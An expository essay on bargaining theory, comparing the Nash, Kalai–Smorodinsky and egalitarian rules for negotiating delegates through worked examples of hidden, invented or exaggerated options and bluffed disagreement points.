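A delegate that has every preference score right can still work from the wrong list of options. Suppose a customer's delegate asks for a $100 refund and the seller's delegate answers that its system can't refund more than half. The limit may be real, or the seller may be hiding the larger refunds. The relevant axiom is IIA, which requires the agreement to stay the same when options that nobody would have chosen disappear. It is the most disputed of Nash's four axioms. Rachmilevitch, in *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*, describes the other three as widely accepted.

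### Where Nash's proof uses IIA

Nash proved that the Nash rule is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry, scale invariance and IIA. It satisfies IIA because an agreement with the highest product on a long list also has the highest product on any shorter list that includes it.

In the earlier problem, side 1 scores one point per unit and the risk-averse side 2 scores 10√y points for y units. The Nash agreement of 67/33 is worth 66.7 points to side 1 and 57.7 to side 2. Nash's argument, which the lecture notes *Bargaining* also set out, shows that any rule satisfying the four axioms must pick this agreement.

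1. *Rescale.* Divide side 1's scores by 66.7 and side 2's by 57.7, so that the agreement with the highest product has scores (1, 1). By scale invariance, this doesn't affect which agreement the rule picks.
2. *Find a boundary.* No feasible pair of rescaled scores adds up to more than 2. Suppose (1.8, 0.4) were feasible. Because the feasible set is convex, every point on the straight line from (1, 1) to (1.8, 0.4) would be feasible too. A tenth of the way along is (1.08, 0.94), with a product of about 1.015. But the highest feasible product is 1, so (1.8, 0.4) can't be feasible. The same argument excludes every other pair that adds up to more than 2.
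3. *Enlarge the problem.* Replace the feasible set with the triangle of all non-negative pairs that add up to at most 2. The triangle is symmetric, so efficiency and symmetry force the rule to pick (1, 1).
4. *Cut it back.* Remove everything in the triangle that isn't feasible. The pair (1, 1) survives, so by IIA the rule still picks it. Undoing the rescaling gives 67 units to side 1 and 33 to side 2.

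Nash's own version uses a large square instead of a triangle, to the same effect.

The proof uses IIA only in the last step, but without it the proof establishes nothing about the real problem. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule satisfies the other three axioms and gives side 1 only 62 units. The triangle also includes impossible options, such as the corner (2, 0), which would give 133 of the 100 units to side 1. So the proof works by adding impossible options, solving the easier problem, and then removing those options. Anyone who thinks that unchosen options can matter will accept the first three steps and reject the fourth.

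A delegate satisfies IIA if it scores each agreement with a formula that doesn't depend on the other available agreements, then picks the one with the highest score. The lecture slides *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (2010) credit this point to Ariel Rubinstein. The Kalai–Smorodinsky formula does depend on the other agreements, because it divides each side's gain by the largest gain available to that side.

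The same slides quote Nash's 1953 geometric reading of IIA, in which the agreement depends only on the shape of the frontier near it. A delegate can therefore check a proposed agreement without knowing every alternative. At 67/33 in the example, moving one more unit to side 1 would raise its gain by 1.5% and lower side 2's by 1.5%, so the product of the gains has stopped rising. At 50/50, moving one unit would raise side 1's gain by 2% and lower side 2's by only 1%, so the Nash agreement must favour side 1 more. The check is conclusive only if the feasible set is convex, because otherwise some distant option might have a higher product.

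### Hidden splits and invented ones

Go back to the 100 units with both sides scoring one point per unit, and remove every agreement that gives side 2 more than 50. The even split is still available and still has the highest product, so the Nash rule stays at 50/50. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, side 1's best possible payoff is still 100 but side 2's has fallen to 50. If side 1 gets x, the rule requires

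x/100 = (100 − x)/50

which gives x ≈ 67. Side 1 gains 17 units because some agreements disappeared that neither rule would have picked.

A counterpart can exploit this by hiding real options or inventing false ones. The delegate acts for side 1, and the counterpart is side 2.

| What is true | What side 1's delegate believes | Side 1 gets under Nash | Side 1 gets under Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|
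| Every split is possible | The truth | 50 | 50 |
| Every split is possible | Side 1 can't get more than 50 | 50 | 33 |
| Side 2 can't get more than 50 | The truth | 50 | 67 |
| Side 2 can't get more than 50 | Every split is possible | 50 | 50 |

The second row represents the refund dispute if the seller is lying about its limit. In the fourth row, the counterpart raises its apparent best payoff from 50 to 100 by inventing agreements that give it nearly everything and that it has no intention of signing. Either lie lowers side 1's payoff by 17 units under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and has no effect under the Nash rule. The lie in the fourth row is less serious for side 1, because it only brings a Kalai–Smorodinsky delegate down to what a Nash delegate would have received anyway.

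The Nash rule no longer protects a side when the counterpart hides the agreement the rule would choose. In the next table, every split is possible, but the counterpart hides those that give side 1 more than a certain number of units.

| Most that side 1 appears able to get | Side 1 gets under Nash | Side 1 gets under Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50 | 44 |
| 50 | 50 | 33 |
| 40 | 40 | 29 |
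| 20 | 20 | 17 |

Side 1 does better under the Nash rule in every row. But once the limit falls below 50, a seller whose lie goes undetected can lower a Nash delegate's payoff as far as it likes.

### What IIA protects against

Errors in the delegate's list of options don't change the agreement picked by a rule that satisfies IIA, as long as the disagreement point stays fixed and the agreement the rule would pick from a combined list is both real and known to the delegate. The combined list contains the real options, the options the delegate believes in, and any lotteries between them. The delegate's list and the true list are each the combined list with some unchosen options removed, so the rule picks the same agreement from all three.

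Suppose a freelancer's delegate and a client must choose one of three contracts, with no lotteries. The scores are gains over no deal.

| Contract | Freelancer | Client | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee | 60 | 60 | 3,600 |
| Hourly rate | 80 | 30 | 2,400 |
| Share of sales | 40 | 70 | 2,800 |

The Nash rule picks the fixed fee. It would do the same if the client concealed the hourly rate, or offered a fourth contract worth 5 to the freelancer and 100 to the client. Three other kinds of error do change the outcome:

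- *A missing option that the rule would have picked.* If the client conceals the fixed fee, the delegate settles for a share of sales. The freelancer loses 20 points and the client gains 10, so the client has a reason to do it.
- *A false option that the rule picks.* The client offers a lower fee plus referrals to other customers, which the delegate scores at 75 for the freelancer and 60 for the client. The product is 4,500, so the delegate accepts. If the referrals never arrive and the contract is worth only 35 without them, the freelancer ends up 25 points worse off than with the fixed fee.
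- *An option with the wrong payoffs.* The client says that the fixed fee is worth only 45 to it. The product falls to 2,700 and the delegate picks the share of sales, although every contract on its list is real and none is missing.

Getting an option's payoffs wrong is the same as removing the true version and adding a false one. This does no harm if neither version would win. For example, if the client claimed that the hourly rate was worth 10 to it rather than 30, the delegate would still choose the fixed fee.

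A delegate that satisfies IIA should therefore focus its checking on the contract it is about to accept and on any contract that would win if the counterpart were lying about that contract's value. It doesn't need to check contracts that would clearly lose. But checking the list won't reveal contracts that are missing from it, so the delegate also has to propose some of its own.

All this assumes that the existing contracts keep the same scores when the list changes. An extra contract may affect how a language model rates the others, and Galeotti and colleagues found that decoys shifted people's agreements in some of their bargaining games. If the scores change, the agreement can change even under a formula that satisfies IIA.

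### Small errors and continuity

Under IIA, options far from the agreement may change by any amount without changing the agreement. *Continuity* is a separate property that covers small errors anywhere in the feasible set, including errors about the chosen option. A rule is continuous if a small enough error in the set can cause only a small change in the agreement. One common measure of the error is the Hausdorff distance, the farthest that any point in either the true set or the mistaken one lies from the nearest point in the other. Nash thought that the value of a game should "depend continuously" on the numbers that describe it, but he did not make continuity one of his bargaining axioms.

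*Continuity of bargaining solutions* (Jansen and Tijs, 1983) discusses which well-known rules have this property. It also studies upper semicontinuity, a version for rules that may return several agreements. Suppose the delegate's estimates of the feasible set converge on the true set, and the agreements picked from those estimates converge on some agreement. Upper semicontinuity requires that agreement to be among those the rule picks from the true set. *Continuity Properties of Bargaining Solutions* (Salonen, 1996) compares three versions of continuity and uses one in a new derivation of the Nash rule.

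A rule can have either property without the other. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule violates IIA, but small omissions change its outcome only slightly. If the counterpart conceals only the splits that give side 1 more than 99 units, side 1 gets 49.7 instead of 50.

For the reverse case, suppose a delegate gets as much as possible for side 1 and considers side 2 only to break ties. This rule satisfies IIA. If each side can have up to 50 units whatever the other gets, the delegate picks 50 for both. Now add an agreement that gives side 1 51 units and side 2 nothing. The delegate picks it, so side 2 loses all 50 of its units while side 1 gains one. The Nash rule would still pick 50 for both.

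Continuity also depends on whether the sides may use lotteries. Suppose the first of two contracts is worth 80 to side 1 and 30 to side 2, and the second is worth 48 and 50. The two sides' values multiply to 2,400 in both cases. If the sides may randomise, the Nash rule picks an even coin toss between the contracts, worth 64 and 40 on average. If the delegate then overrates the second contract by one point for side 2, the chance of the first contract falls from 50% to 46%. Without lotteries, the same error breaks the tie in favour of the second contract, and side 1 loses its chance of getting 80.

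### The Nash rule on a finite list

Many of the lists a delegate sees will be short and won't allow a coin toss between options. Nash's proof relied on convexity, so it doesn't cover these lists directly. Mariotti (1998), in *Nash bargaining theory when the number of alternatives can be finite*, derived the Nash rule for collections of problems that include finite lists or consist only of them. The extended rule picks the option with the highest product of the parties' gains over no agreement, or all such options if there is a tie.

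The rule can't always avoid ties. As Galeotti and colleagues point out, if the only contracts pay (40, 60) and (60, 40), no single choice can be both symmetric and efficient. IIA therefore has to cover rules that pick several options. If the list is shortened and at least one of the picked options remains, the rule must pick exactly those that remain. Someone still has to break the tie, so a delegate should agree with the counterpart on a tie-breaking method before either side sees the list.

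Two contracts from the experiments by Galeotti and colleagues show how much an invented option can matter. One pays (40, 120) and the other (60, 60). The Nash rule picks the first because its product of payoffs is higher, at 4,800 against 3,600. A finite version of the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule expresses each side's payoff as a fraction of that side's best payoff, then picks the contract whose lower fraction is highest. It also picks the first, at 0.67 against 0.5.

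Now side 1 adds a third contract that pays (155, 5). Its product is 775, too low to change the Nash rule's choice. But side 1's best payoff is now 155, which lowers the first contract's score to 40/155, or 0.26. The second contract scores 60/155, or 0.39, and wins. Side 1 gains 20 and side 2 loses 60 because of a contract that side 2 would never have signed while the others were available.

### Are unchosen options irrelevant?

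The usual intuition for IIA, as given in *Bargaining*, is that an outcome only becomes easier to justify as its rivals disappear. Luce and Raiffa objected that the rivals may have been part of the justification. When all splits of the 100 units are possible, each side settles for half of its best outcome. If every agreement that gives side 2 more than 50 is then removed, IIA keeps the even split, so side 2 gets its best possible outcome while side 1 still gets only half of its own. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule instead gives both sides the same fraction of their best outcomes, which here is two thirds.

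The same objection applies when a negotiator uses one-sided options as bargaining chips, offering to drop its most extreme demands if the other side drops its own. Under IIA, one side could lose all its chips and still get the same deal. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives and generalized Nash bargaining solutions* (Nakamura, 2025) presents this as the central problem with the axiom, since it prevents the outcome from reflecting a shift in bargaining power. The philosophical paper *Bargaining and Justice* (1985) also argues against IIA while examining what rational bargaining implies for principles of justice.

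The Nash rule always gives each side at least half of its largest possible gain, which limits how badly it can treat a side whose strong options it ignores. Rachmilevitch cites Sobel's proof of this. Side 1 gets exactly half after the removal, so the example is the worst case. Rachmilevitch also cites Moulin's 1983 result that the Nash rule is the only one that combines this minimum with IIA. The minimum can fail without lotteries, as it does with the three contracts in the last example, where the Nash rule gives side 1 only 40 of a possible 155.

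The best reply to the objection is that real negotiations don't come with an agreed list of options, so somebody has to decide which far-fetched agreements count as possible. A salary negotiation could include an offer of twice the market rate, if the employer would rather pay that than leave the job unfilled. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, whether this offer counts as an option affects the salary. Under IIA, the two sides don't have to decide whether it counts, as long as they would never settle on it, so the outcome depends less on how somebody specified the problem.

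IIA is also easier to defend when the parties share a standard for judging outcomes. Engineers who assign radio channels to minimise interference have no reason to change the best plan because a worse one becomes unavailable. Nakamura accepts that the criticism of IIA fails when such a standard exists, but adds that scale invariance then becomes questionable. The hospital manager who wants the scanner to treat as many patients as possible is in this position, because the manager cares about the number of patients per hour and not about either department's bargaining chips.

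Mariotti's *Fair Bargains* derives the Nash rule without assuming IIA, using a fairness principle called Suppes–Sen dominance instead. One agreement dominates another if it is better for both sides, either as it stands or after the two sides swap payoffs.

Suppose one contract pays (40, 120) and another pays (60, 60). Scale invariance lets us multiply side 2's scores by 0.6, which gives (40, 72) and (60, 36). Swapping the payoffs of the first contract gives (72, 40), which is better for both sides than (60, 36). Such a multiplier exists exactly when the first contract has the higher product. This argument doesn't use IIA, but the swap treats the two sides' points as comparable on a scale chosen to produce this result. Someone who thinks side 1 deserves more than 50 after the removal can object to that comparison instead of to IIA.

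### When the delegate can't verify the list

The objection to IIA is persuasive when the unchosen options are real and both sides know it. If a published capacity limit prevents side 2 from using more than 50 units, side 1's delegate can reasonably argue for more than half. But if the counterpart wrote the list of options, the unchosen ones are mostly evidence of what it wanted the delegate to believe.

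The table of true and believed splits supports IIA more strongly than a general appeal to robustness does. A Kalai–Smorodinsky delegate beats a Nash delegate only in the third row, where side 2 really can't get more than 50 and the delegate knows it. A counterpart that controls the list will never leave the delegate in that row, because it gains 17 units by inventing larger shares for itself. In the other rows, the Kalai–Smorodinsky delegate gets 50 or 33, while the Nash delegate always gets 50. This argument doesn't apply when the principal or a neutral platform supplies the list, and the principal may then lose 17 units if the delegate ignores the unchosen options.

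Many lists will fall somewhere in between, as do some bargaining rules. Nakamura's *weak IIA* applies only when the two sides' best payoffs are equal to each other, both before and after options are removed. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules both satisfy it, so the earlier test that caps both sides at 70 units can't distinguish them. To find out whether a delegate satisfies full IIA, the tester has to remove options from one side only.

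Nakamura proves that every rule that satisfies weak IIA and a few standard axioms scores agreements with weighted products. In a simple case, let p and q be the fractions of their best payoffs that sides 1 and 2 would get. The rule scores each agreement at

p^w × q^(1−w)

and uses whichever weight w in a permitted range gives the lowest score. It then picks the agreement with the highest score. If the only permitted weight is ½, this is the Nash rule. If every weight from 0 to 1 is permitted, it is the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.

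With weights from 0.4 to 0.6, removing the agreements that give side 2 more than 50 moves the outcome from 50/50 to 60/40. A delegate using this rule would lose 10 units instead of 17 to either lie in the table, and would gain 10 when the limit on side 2 was real and known. The delegate could narrow the range when the counterpart wrote the list of options and widen it when a neutral platform did. But if the counterpart hides every split that gives side 1 more than 20 units, side 1 gets at most 20 whatever the range.

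## Monotonicity: when the options improve or the best option is exaggerated

A counterpart may hide or invent options, but a delegate can also have a reason to hide an option it has discovered. Under the Nash rule, this can happen even when the new option improves what both sides could get. Suppose two companies can agree on one of three contracts or on a lottery between contracts, and each gets 0 if they reach no deal. This time the delegate acts for side 2.

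| Contract | Side 1 | Side 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100 |
| B | 75 | 75 |
| C | 100 | 0 |

The Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules all pick B. Then side 2's delegate learns of contract D, worth 100 to side 1 and 70 to side 2. Whatever payoff side 1 demands, side 2 can now get at least as much as before, and usually more. For example, if side 1 demands 90, the most side 2 can get rises from 30 to 73. Each side's best possible payoff is still 100.

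The efficient agreements are now lotteries between A and D. If side 1 gets x, side 2 gets 100 − 0.3x. The Nash product x(100 − 0.3x) keeps rising until x reaches 100, so the Nash rule picks D. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule sets x equal to 100 − 0.3x, so each side gets about 77. The agreement is a lottery with a 77% chance of D and a 23% chance of A.

| Contracts on the list | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
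|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 75 / 75 | 75 / 75 | 75 / 75 |
| A, B, C, D | 100 / 70 | 77 / 77 | 77 / 77 |

Side 2 loses 5 points under the Nash rule because, starting from D, side 1 would have to give up 10 points to raise side 2 by 3. That would cut side 1's gain by 10% and raise side 2's by only about 4%, so the product of their gains would fall.

The loss can be much larger. If a contract worth 50 to side 1 and 100 to side 2 replaces B, the Nash rule picks it. Adding D then moves the Nash agreement to 100 for side 1 and 70 for side 2, so side 2 loses 30 points. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the same addition raises each side from 67 to 81 points.

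### Individual, restricted and strong monotonicity

Individual monotonicity rules out side 2's loss, because D improves side 2's options without changing side 1's best payoff. Kıbrıs also describes a weaker axiom, *restricted monotonicity*, which applies only when both sides' best payoffs stay the same. The Nash rule violates this weaker axiom too.

*Strong monotonicity* requires that adding options never leave either side worse off, even if the sides' best payoffs change. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule violates it. Under that rule, lifting the earlier 50-unit cap on side 2 cuts side 1's share from 67 to 50. Individual monotonicity permits this loss because side 2's best payoff has risen. The egalitarian rule is strongly monotonic, so neither D nor lifting the cap can hurt either side.

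The proof that individual monotonicity singles out the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule shrinks the problem and then adds options back, whereas Nash enlarged the problem and then removed options. In *Bargaining Solutions*, Demuynck (2026) begins by rescaling each side's scores, subtracting its no-deal score and dividing by its largest possible gain, so that no deal scores 0 and the best payoff scores 1 for each side.

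In the problem with four contracts, the Kalai–Smorodinsky agreement gives each side a score of about 0.77. A smaller problem contains only that agreement, no deal, the two corners (1, 0) and (0, 1), and lotteries between them. This problem is symmetric, so any efficient and symmetric rule must give each side 0.77. Putting the other agreements back doesn't change either side's best payoff, so monotonicity guarantees each side at least 0.77. No feasible agreement gives one side more than that without giving the other less, so the rule must still give each side 0.77.

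### Searching, concealing and sabotaging

Under the Nash rule, side 2's delegate does best to keep D to itself. If it hasn't found D, it has no reason to spend time or money looking. The two sides then sign B for 75 each, although a lottery with D could have given each 77. Withholding D works only if side 1's delegate doesn't find it too, since side 1 would gain 25 points by proposing it.

Samet and Kalai (1985), in *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games*, prove more broadly that when self-interested members of a group choose how much to cooperate, monotonicity is necessary and sufficient for them to cooperate fully. Given other weak axioms, only egalitarian rules are monotonic in the paper's sense.

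The same incentive can lead one side to damage the other's equipment. Suppose two firms divide 100 hours on a machine, and firm 2 earns one point per hour. Firm 1 earns three points per hour for its first 25 hours and a third of a point per hour after that. The Nash rule gives 25 hours to firm 1 and 75 to firm 2. Firm 1 then buys better tools and earns 3⅓ points per hour until it reaches its maximum of 100 points after 30 hours. The Nash rule now gives 30 hours to firm 1, so firm 2 loses 5 hours because its partner became more productive, and it would gain by breaking the new tools.

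Chen and Maskin (1999), in *Bargaining, Production, and Monotonicity in Economic Environments*, suggest that a monotonicity axiom may be needed to remove such incentives. In their model, two parties divide a stock of inputs and then produce separately. Only the egalitarian rule is efficient, treats identical parties equally and never lets better technology hurt either party. But when the parties divide a single good and each extra unit is worth less than the one before, halving the good also meets all three conditions. Halving avoids the conflict because it depends on the good, not on the scores, but it can be wasteful when there are several goods and the parties want different ones.

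#### Concealment under a monotonic rule

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule does not necessarily lead delegates to reveal more. *On the Strategic Disclosure of Feasible Options in Bargaining* (de Clippel and Eliaz, 2011) studies two bargainers who each know one feasible way to divide what amounts to 100 units. Neither knows the other's option, and they decide at the same time whether to reveal their own. If only one reveals an option, that option becomes the agreement. If both do, the bargaining rule picks one of the options or a lottery between them. If neither does, both get nothing.

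When every division is equally likely, each bargainer conceals an option that would give it too small a share. The table shows the equilibrium in which both follow the same strategy.

| Rule | Conceals an option worth less than | Chance that both conceal |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss between the options | 23.6 units | 5.6% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 22 units | 4.8% |
| Nash | 18.3 units | 3.3% |

De Clippel and Eliaz prove that every rule in a broad class of efficient and symmetric rules leads to some concealment, and that the Nash rule leads to the least.

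For example, suppose side 1 knows of a 20/80 division and side 2 reveals a 40/60 division. Side 1 gets 40 if it keeps the 20/80 division to itself. If it reveals that division, the Nash rule still picks 40/60, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule picks a lottery that gives side 1 only 33 on average. Individual monotonicity no longer protects side 1 because the extra option has raised side 2's best payoff from 60 to 80, but IIA still does.

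Which options a delegate has to be careful about revealing therefore depends on the bargaining rule. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, its principal can end up worse off if it reveals an option that raises the counterpart's best payoff. Under the Nash rule, the same can happen if it reveals an option like D, which gives the counterpart a great deal and lowers the principal's own payoff only slightly.

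Strong monotonicity would remove the incentive to conceal options in this model, but it would waste more than concealment does. If the only known division is 40/60, the egalitarian rule gives each side 40 and discards 20 units. Both bargainers would always reveal their options under this rule, but it would waste about 17 of the 100 units on average, compared with about 3 lost to concealment under the Nash rule.

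Bargainers who can choose when to reveal their options reveal good ones immediately and hold back the less favourable ones. When options are evenly distributed, this delay leaves them worse off under all three rules in the table than a single simultaneous round does. A platform could reduce the delay by requiring both delegates to submit their options by the same deadline.

Whether a side can gain by lying also depends on what the sides are dividing. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), in *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains*, studied software agents that share out tasks such as deliveries. When an extra task adds less cost to a long list than to a short one, and the agents draw lots to decide who does everything, neither can gain by lying. In a wider class of problems, where doing two sets of tasks together costs no more than doing them separately,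 an agent can often gain by inventing a task, even without knowing all of the other agent's goals.

### Whoever sets the best option sets the scale

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is the egalitarian rule applied after rescaling each side's scores:

(score − no-deal score) / (best score − no-deal score)

The rule gives both sides the same rescaled score, on a scale from 0 to 1. A side's best score is in the denominator, so a side that makes its best option look better also makes its real gains look smaller, and it receives more to compensate.

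Suppose the sides are dividing 100 units without lotteries. The counterpart invents an exclusive deal that it says would be worth M to itself and would leave side 1 no better off than no deal. If the delegate believes this, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives side 1 a share x such that x/100 = (100 − x)/M.

| Best payoff the counterpart claims | Side 1 gets under Kalai–Smorodinsky | Side 1 gets under Nash |
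|---|---|---|
| 100 (the truth) | 50 | 50 |
| 150 | 40 | 50 |
| 200 | 33 | 50 |
| 300 | 25 | 50 |
| 900 | 10 | 50 |

Side 1's share has no lower limit. The Nash rule ignores the invented deal because the product of the two sides' gains from it is zero. A delegate that uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule could test the claim by offering the exclusive deal for a payment of 200. A counterpart that really expected to make 900 from the deal should accept.

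#### Min–max normalisation

Engineers can introduce the same weakness without choosing a bargaining rule. Min–max normalisation, a routine way of putting different measures on one scale, subtracts the lowest value on a list from each value and divides by the difference between the highest and the lowest. Applied to each side's scores for a list of contracts, it is almost the same as the Kalai–Smorodinsky rescaling, except that the worst contract takes the place of no deal and the best contract may be one that the other side would refuse. Kıbrıs notes that in 1978 Kalai and Rosenthal studied a version of the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule with this last feature.

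These differences let absurd proposals affect the outcome. Suppose the delegate normalises the scores and then picks the split with the highest product, so its developer thinks it follows the Nash rule. The counterpart proposes that side 1 hand over 50 units of its own money on top of the full 100. Side 1's lowest score falls from 0 to −50, and the delegate now maximises

(x + 50) × (100 − x)

which peaks at x = 25. Side 1 loses half of its share to a proposal that nobody would sign. Dividing by the range does no harm here. The mistake is the zero. The delegate should first delete every option that either side would refuse in favour of no deal, then measure gains from the no-deal scores.

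If the delegate adds the normalised scores, as the relative utilitarian rule does, the counterpart gains by understating its best option instead. Suppose it hides every split that gives it more than 99 units. Each of its units now counts for 1/99 while each of side 1's counts for 1/100, so the split with the largest sum gives the counterpart 99 units. The example is extreme because both sides value every unit equally, which makes all the splits tie when the list is complete. Still, a developer who uses this rule makes the outcome depend on the best options in a list that the counterpart may have written.

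One remedy is to fix the range before anyone proposes an option. Chen and Maskin suggest that each bargainer's scale could run up to the best outcome it can conceive of under any possible technology, so that a new option doesn't move the scale. A delegate could set a similar scale from price records or a published budget. It would then use the egalitarian rule on a fixed scale, and would have to defend that scale as a fair way to compare the two sides.

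The choice of rule offers little protection if the counterpart can invent all of its scores. The forum post *Lying in negotiations* considers a counterpart that knows the delegate's true scores and may claim any scores for itself. Such a counterpart can obtain any agreement that the rule would pick for some possible counterpart. Under the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules, this includes every agreement that both sides prefer to no deal. To get a 1/99 split, the counterpart can claim that it would rather walk away than accept any other split. The post's suggested defences include concealing one's own preferences and investigating the other side's, both of which a delegate can do under any rule.

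### What each rule gives up

Contract D completes the argument that no efficient and symmetric rule satisfies scale invariance, IIA and individual monotonicity together, though a delegate's designer can choose one that satisfies any two of them.

| Rule | Scale invariance | IIA | Individual monotonicity | Strong monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Yes | No | Yes | No |
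| Egalitarian | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Nash rule does not guarantee that each party benefits when the options improve. This matters most when the delegates are meant to find options together, as in a long negotiation over a supply contract, and less when they are dividing a fixed refund and there is little to discover.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule does not protect against false claims about the best options. However, its agreement stays the same if unchosen options disappear without changing either side's best payoff. A delegate using the rule can therefore concentrate on verifying the proposed agreement, the no-deal payoffs and each side's best option. The counterpart's best option may be the hardest of these to check.

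The egalitarian rule gives up independence from units and can also waste gains that only one side could enjoy. Rachmilevitch explains in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2012) that the rule treats scores as real quantities, such as how much each side would be willing to pay. A delegate that only has ratings out of 10 has no such quantity to equalise.

When the description of the problem is correct, choosing between the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules has a limited effect. In *A Metric on Solutions of the Bargaining Problem*, Steinerberger (2026) rescales both sides' scores to run from 0 to 1 and looks for the problem on which the two rules differ most. The widest gap occurs in the earlier example with a contract worth 50 to side 1 and 100 to side 2, where the Nash rule picks 50/100 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule picks 67/67. These agreements are about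 0.37 apart in straight-line distance, so the choice of rule can't change either side's score by more than about 37 points. By comparison, a delegate that believes the claim of 900 in the table above loses 40 points.

Steinerberger also finds that a rule proposed by Anbarci and Bigelow in 1988 lies almost exactly between the two. It picks the efficient agreement for which a straight line from the disagreement point divides the feasible set into two equal areas. In the example with the widest gap, side 1 gets about 63 and side 2 gets 75. This looks like an attractive compromise, but the delegate would have to check far more of the list, because any option that changes the area on one side of the line can change the agreement.

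The conflict is worse with three or more parties, because no rule can then combine even efficiency, symmetry and monotonicity, as Goel and Krishnaswamy (2018) note in *Implementing the Lexicographic Maxmin Bargaining Solution*. Suppose two companies want different suppliers and a third is equally happy with either. A coin toss gives each of the first two half of its best payoff on average, and gives the third its full best payoff. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would also hold the third company to half, which helps nobody. Imai (1983), in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, avoids this waste by raising the lowest rescaled payoff as far as possible, then the next lowest, and so on. The third company then gets its full payoff, but Imai's rule is monotonic only across a restricted set of comparable problems.

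## The disagreement point: when the outcome of no deal is uncertain or bluffed

The Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules all measure gains from the disagreement point, and all three take that point as given. When two sides divide 100 units and count one point per unit, each rule gives a side its no-deal payoff plus half of what remains. Side 1 therefore gets

x₁ = 50 + (d₁ − d₂)/2

If side 1's payoff from no deal rises from 0 to 20, all three rules change the split from 50/50 to 60/40. The split changes by the same amount if side 1 has no such alternative but the other side believes it does, so a side whose bluff is believed gains half the amount it overstates.

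The axioms of the last three sections don't protect against an uncertain or bluffed disagreement point. IIA and individual monotonicity compare only problems that have the same disagreement point. Scale invariance applies to a changed disagreement point only if every other score on the same scale changes by the same rescaling.

### What a believed bluff is worth

The figure of one half depends on the frontier being a straight line. In the next table, side 2, the counterpart, has no alternative but convinces side 1's delegate that it could get 20 without a deal. The entries show side 2's payoff before and after the bluff.

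| Problem | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units, both sides count one point per unit | 50 → 60 | 50 → 60 | 50 → 60 |
| 100 units, side 2 scores y units at 10√y points | 33 → 56 | 38 → 56 | 38 → 64 |
| Contracts worth 0/100, 75/75 and 100/0, with lotteries | 75 → 75 | 75 → 78 | 75 → 80 |

In the second row, the risk-averse side 2 falsely claims it would have 20 units without a deal. This bluff gains it more than 20 units under the Nash and egalitarian rules, and about 18 under Kalai–Smorodinsky. Side 2 values a certain 20 units at about 45 points on its 100-point scale, so the bluff raises its claimed no-deal payoff to that level. Under the Nash rule, a party can gain by pretending to be less risk-averse or by pretending to have an alternative, and a risk-averse party gains more by pretending to have an alternative.

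In the third row, side 2's claim doesn't change the deal the Nash rule picks. Raising side 2's payoff one point above 75 would lower side 1's by three, which reduces the product of the gains unless side 2 claims a no-deal payoff above 50. It takes a large claim to move the rule away from a compromise that is much better than the deals near it.

Short lists without lotteries behave similarly, except that the outcome eventually jumps. Under the Nash rule, the freelancer's fixed fee (60/60) beats the share of sales (40/70) until the client claims that walking away is worth more than 40 to it. The rule then picks the share of sales, and the freelancer drops from 60 points to 40.

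A counterpart can also claim too much. If side 1 really could get 30 elsewhere and side 2 claims it could get 80, the delegate will conclude that no division of 100 units satisfies both and will end the talks.

### Axioms about the disagreement point

The best-known axiom here is *disagreement-point monotonicity*: if a side's no-deal payoff rises and nothing else changes, that side does not end up worse off. Van Damme and Lang (2022), in *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information*, trace it to Thomson's 1987 work and note that all the major bargaining rules satisfy it. The axiom ensures that an agent whose principal has a real alternative is not penalized for it, but it doesn't deter bluffing, because the rule itself never leaves a bluffer worse off when the bluff is believed.

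A strict version requires the side's payoff to rise every time. *Disagreement point axioms and the egalitarian bargaining solution* (2011) shows that, for two parties, the egalitarian rule is the only one that satisfies this version, IIA and some standard requirements. That fits the last row of the table, where bluffing gains the most under the egalitarian rule.

A second axiom concerns timing. Suppose a delegate has to decide whether to sign now or wait until it learns what its alternative is. *Disagreement-point concavity*, which Chun and Thomson (1990) studied in *Bargaining with Uncertain Disagreement Points*, requires that neither side lose on average by signing now. If the disagreement point will turn out to be d with probability p and e otherwise, then for each side

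F(S, pd + (1 − p)e) ≥ pF(S, d) + (1 − p)F(S, e)

On the left, the sides bargain today and use the average no-deal payoffs. On the right, they wait for the news and then bargain.

Suppose company 2 in the three-contract example has applied for a grant that would let it work alone, and has a 50% chance of getting it. Without a deal, company 2 gets 80 if it receives the grant and 0 if it doesn't. Company 1 gets 0 without a deal in both cases.

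| Rule | No grant | Grant | Average if they wait | If they sign now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 75 / 75 | 30 / 90 | 52.5 / 82.5 | 75 / 75 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 75 / 75 | 30 / 90 | 52.5 / 82.5 | 58.5 / 80.5 |
| Egalitarian | 75 / 75 | 15 / 95 | 45 / 85 | 45 / 85 |

Under the first two rules, company 2's delegate should stall until the grant decision, and company 1's should push to sign today. Under the egalitarian rule, neither has a reason to delay. In a plain split of 100 units, timing doesn't matter because all three rules give the same average payoffs whether or not the sides wait.

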